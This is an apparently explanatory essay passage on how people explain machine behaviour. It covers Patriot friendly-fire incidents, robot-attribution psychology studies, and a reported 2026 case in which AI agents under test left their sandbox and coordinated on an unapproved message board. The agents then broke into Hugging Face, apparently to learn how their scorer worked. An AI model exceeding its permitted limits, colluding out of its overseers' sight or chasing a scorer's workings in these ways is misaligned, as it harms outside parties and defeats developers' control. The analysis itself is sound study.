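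Hawley's explanation begins years before the war, when engineers automated more and more of the system and the crew's job gradually changed from operating it to supervising it. Few people asked what the crew would still have to do or whether they could do it. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but nobody fully corrected this or covered it in crew training. Crews practised routines, and the Army often gave inexperienced people the key positions. The Army's inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

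These habits did so much damage in 2003 partly because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. By Hawley's count, US Patriot units made 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. They therefore fired on about one friendly flight in 20,000, but 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2 per cent of engagements.

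The board described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which it thought heavy missile attacks would require. That design made sense against large numbers of enemy missiles, but in 2003 the Patriots were operating among many friendly aircraft. This design explanation depends on what the designers expected. It accounts for a pattern of mistakes but not for why a particular aircraft was shot down. The board said the identification system generally "performed very poorly", so other aircraft had presumably failed to answer it without being shot down.

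The crews' intentions explain something, because a crew with different training might have waited, and the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control for that reason. But the case shows that a person can approve a target without the approval explaining much about why that target came up. If a crew always accepts the computer's label, the result depends on the label, even though a person approves the target.

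Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and disciplined nobody in either case. White's father said he did not hold the young operators responsible. Their decisions still help to explain the deaths, as a failed power supply does, but responsibility also depends on other things, such as what people could have known and what anyone could fairly expect of them in a minute.

### How people explain machines

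The crews were explaining what they took to be a missile. Psychologists have more directly studied when people attribute a machine's movements to a mind, mostly using robots.

An observer's beliefs about a machine's operator can affect how the observer responds, even when the machine behaves the same way. In *I See What You Mean*, Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012) showed participants a human or robot face that looked to one side before a target appeared. People generally respond faster to a target when a face has just looked towards it. This effect was larger when participants believed that they were watching human behaviour. Telling them that a human controlled the robot's eyes increased the effect, and telling them that the human face belonged to a mannequin reduced it.

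So a belief about who is in control affects even a fast shift of attention. But the experimenters changed only the instructions, and the robot had no more of a mind when participants thought somebody was steering its eyes. Similarly, an observer's beliefs about a steered missile don't alter its course, although a new decision by the officer steering it can.

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues showed participants 34 short picture stories about a childlike robot called iCub. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation (0) and one that mentioned mental states (100). The average was about 41, so participants leaned towards the mechanical explanation but often accepted the mental one.

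An average near the middle could mean that people were unsure what the robot was, that they thought both explanations were partly right, or that they treated different stories differently. With one slider, participants could not say that a programmer's purpose explained why the robot had an ability and that a sensor explained why it moved at that moment.

*People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (De Graaf and Malle, 2019) compared how people explain, in their own words, the behaviour of robots and humans. People used the same kinds of explanation for both, including beliefs and desires, though not equally often or in quite the same way.

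This suggests that the sailor who says "It's trying to hit us" is doing what comes naturally, but it is not evidence that he is right about the missile. All three experiments measured what people attribute to machines, and none tested whether those attributions were correct. They also concerned robots, not weapons, so the results may not carry over to a torpedo or a symbol on a radar screen.

### An attack that nobody ordered

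In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. As far as is known, nobody had wanted this attack, whereas in all the weapons cases somebody had wanted an attack of some kind. The agents were programs in which a language model takes actions, such as running code, to complete a task, and OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) attributes the attack of 11 to 13 July to a swarm of the company's own agents. OpenAI recognised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

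METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI's purpose explains why the agents were running and why they were working on problems about breaking into computers, but not why they attacked a real company. The changed-wishes test can be applied here without imagining different wishes, because the developers already wanted the agents to stay inside the test environment and the agents left it anyway. In this respect the case resembles the torpedo that a crewman launches by leaning on a switch, except that OpenAI meant to start the agents but did not mean them to reach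 the company.

METR attributed an aim to the agents, judging that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. As the report's title indicates, the investigators looked at what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. Nobody has evidence about reasoning or cooperation for a homing missile, which writes nothing down and sends no messages about its plans.

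Such evidence can distinguish between the two aims, since a break-in could serve either. But an agent's written reasoning may leave out part of what produced its actions, and a message to another agent may repeat a common phrase from the model's training text. The evidence is stronger if the actions fit the written reasons and would have been odd without them. METR's wording was suitably cautious. Its judgement was about the attack as a whole, and the 700 agents may not all have had the same aim.

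An account of the agents' design could be correct without replacing this talk of aims, because explaining where an aim came from doesn't show that there is no aim. Suppose that training had rewarded agents for high scores. Finding out how a scorer works can help to raise a score, so training might have strengthened a tendency to look for such information whether or not any engineer wanted it to. This explanation wouldn't require anyone to have intended the result, much like Millikan's account of a function that comes from a history of selection.

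For a homing missile, the design account is better because turn = k × error predicts each turn better than the supposed desire does. Nobody has published a comparable rule for these agents. The explanation that training rewarded high scores is much too general to predict that they would share files or break into a particular company. Bennett's condition is that an aim is worth citing if it unites many different actions that no single mechanism unites. An attack by hundreds of agents seems more likely to meet that condition than a missile's turns. Someone may still find a simpler mechanism, such as most agents copying whatever they read on the board.

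If all the agents had the same training and the same test, neither the aim nor the training explains why about 700 joined and about 500 did not. The explanation would have to be something that differed between them, such as which messages they received.

Whether any of the agents *intended* to break in is a separate question, because an agent can pursue information about a scorer for a while and still drop it as soon as something else comes up. An agent would give evidence of commitment if, for instance, it settled on a plan, turned down easier ways to spend its time and kept to the plan when it met obstacles. Neither the number of messages nor the number of agents shows this.

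The inferred aim still matters in practice. Locking the answers away would keep them from an agent that wanted to steal them, but an agent that wanted to know how the scorer worked would have as much reason to break in as before.
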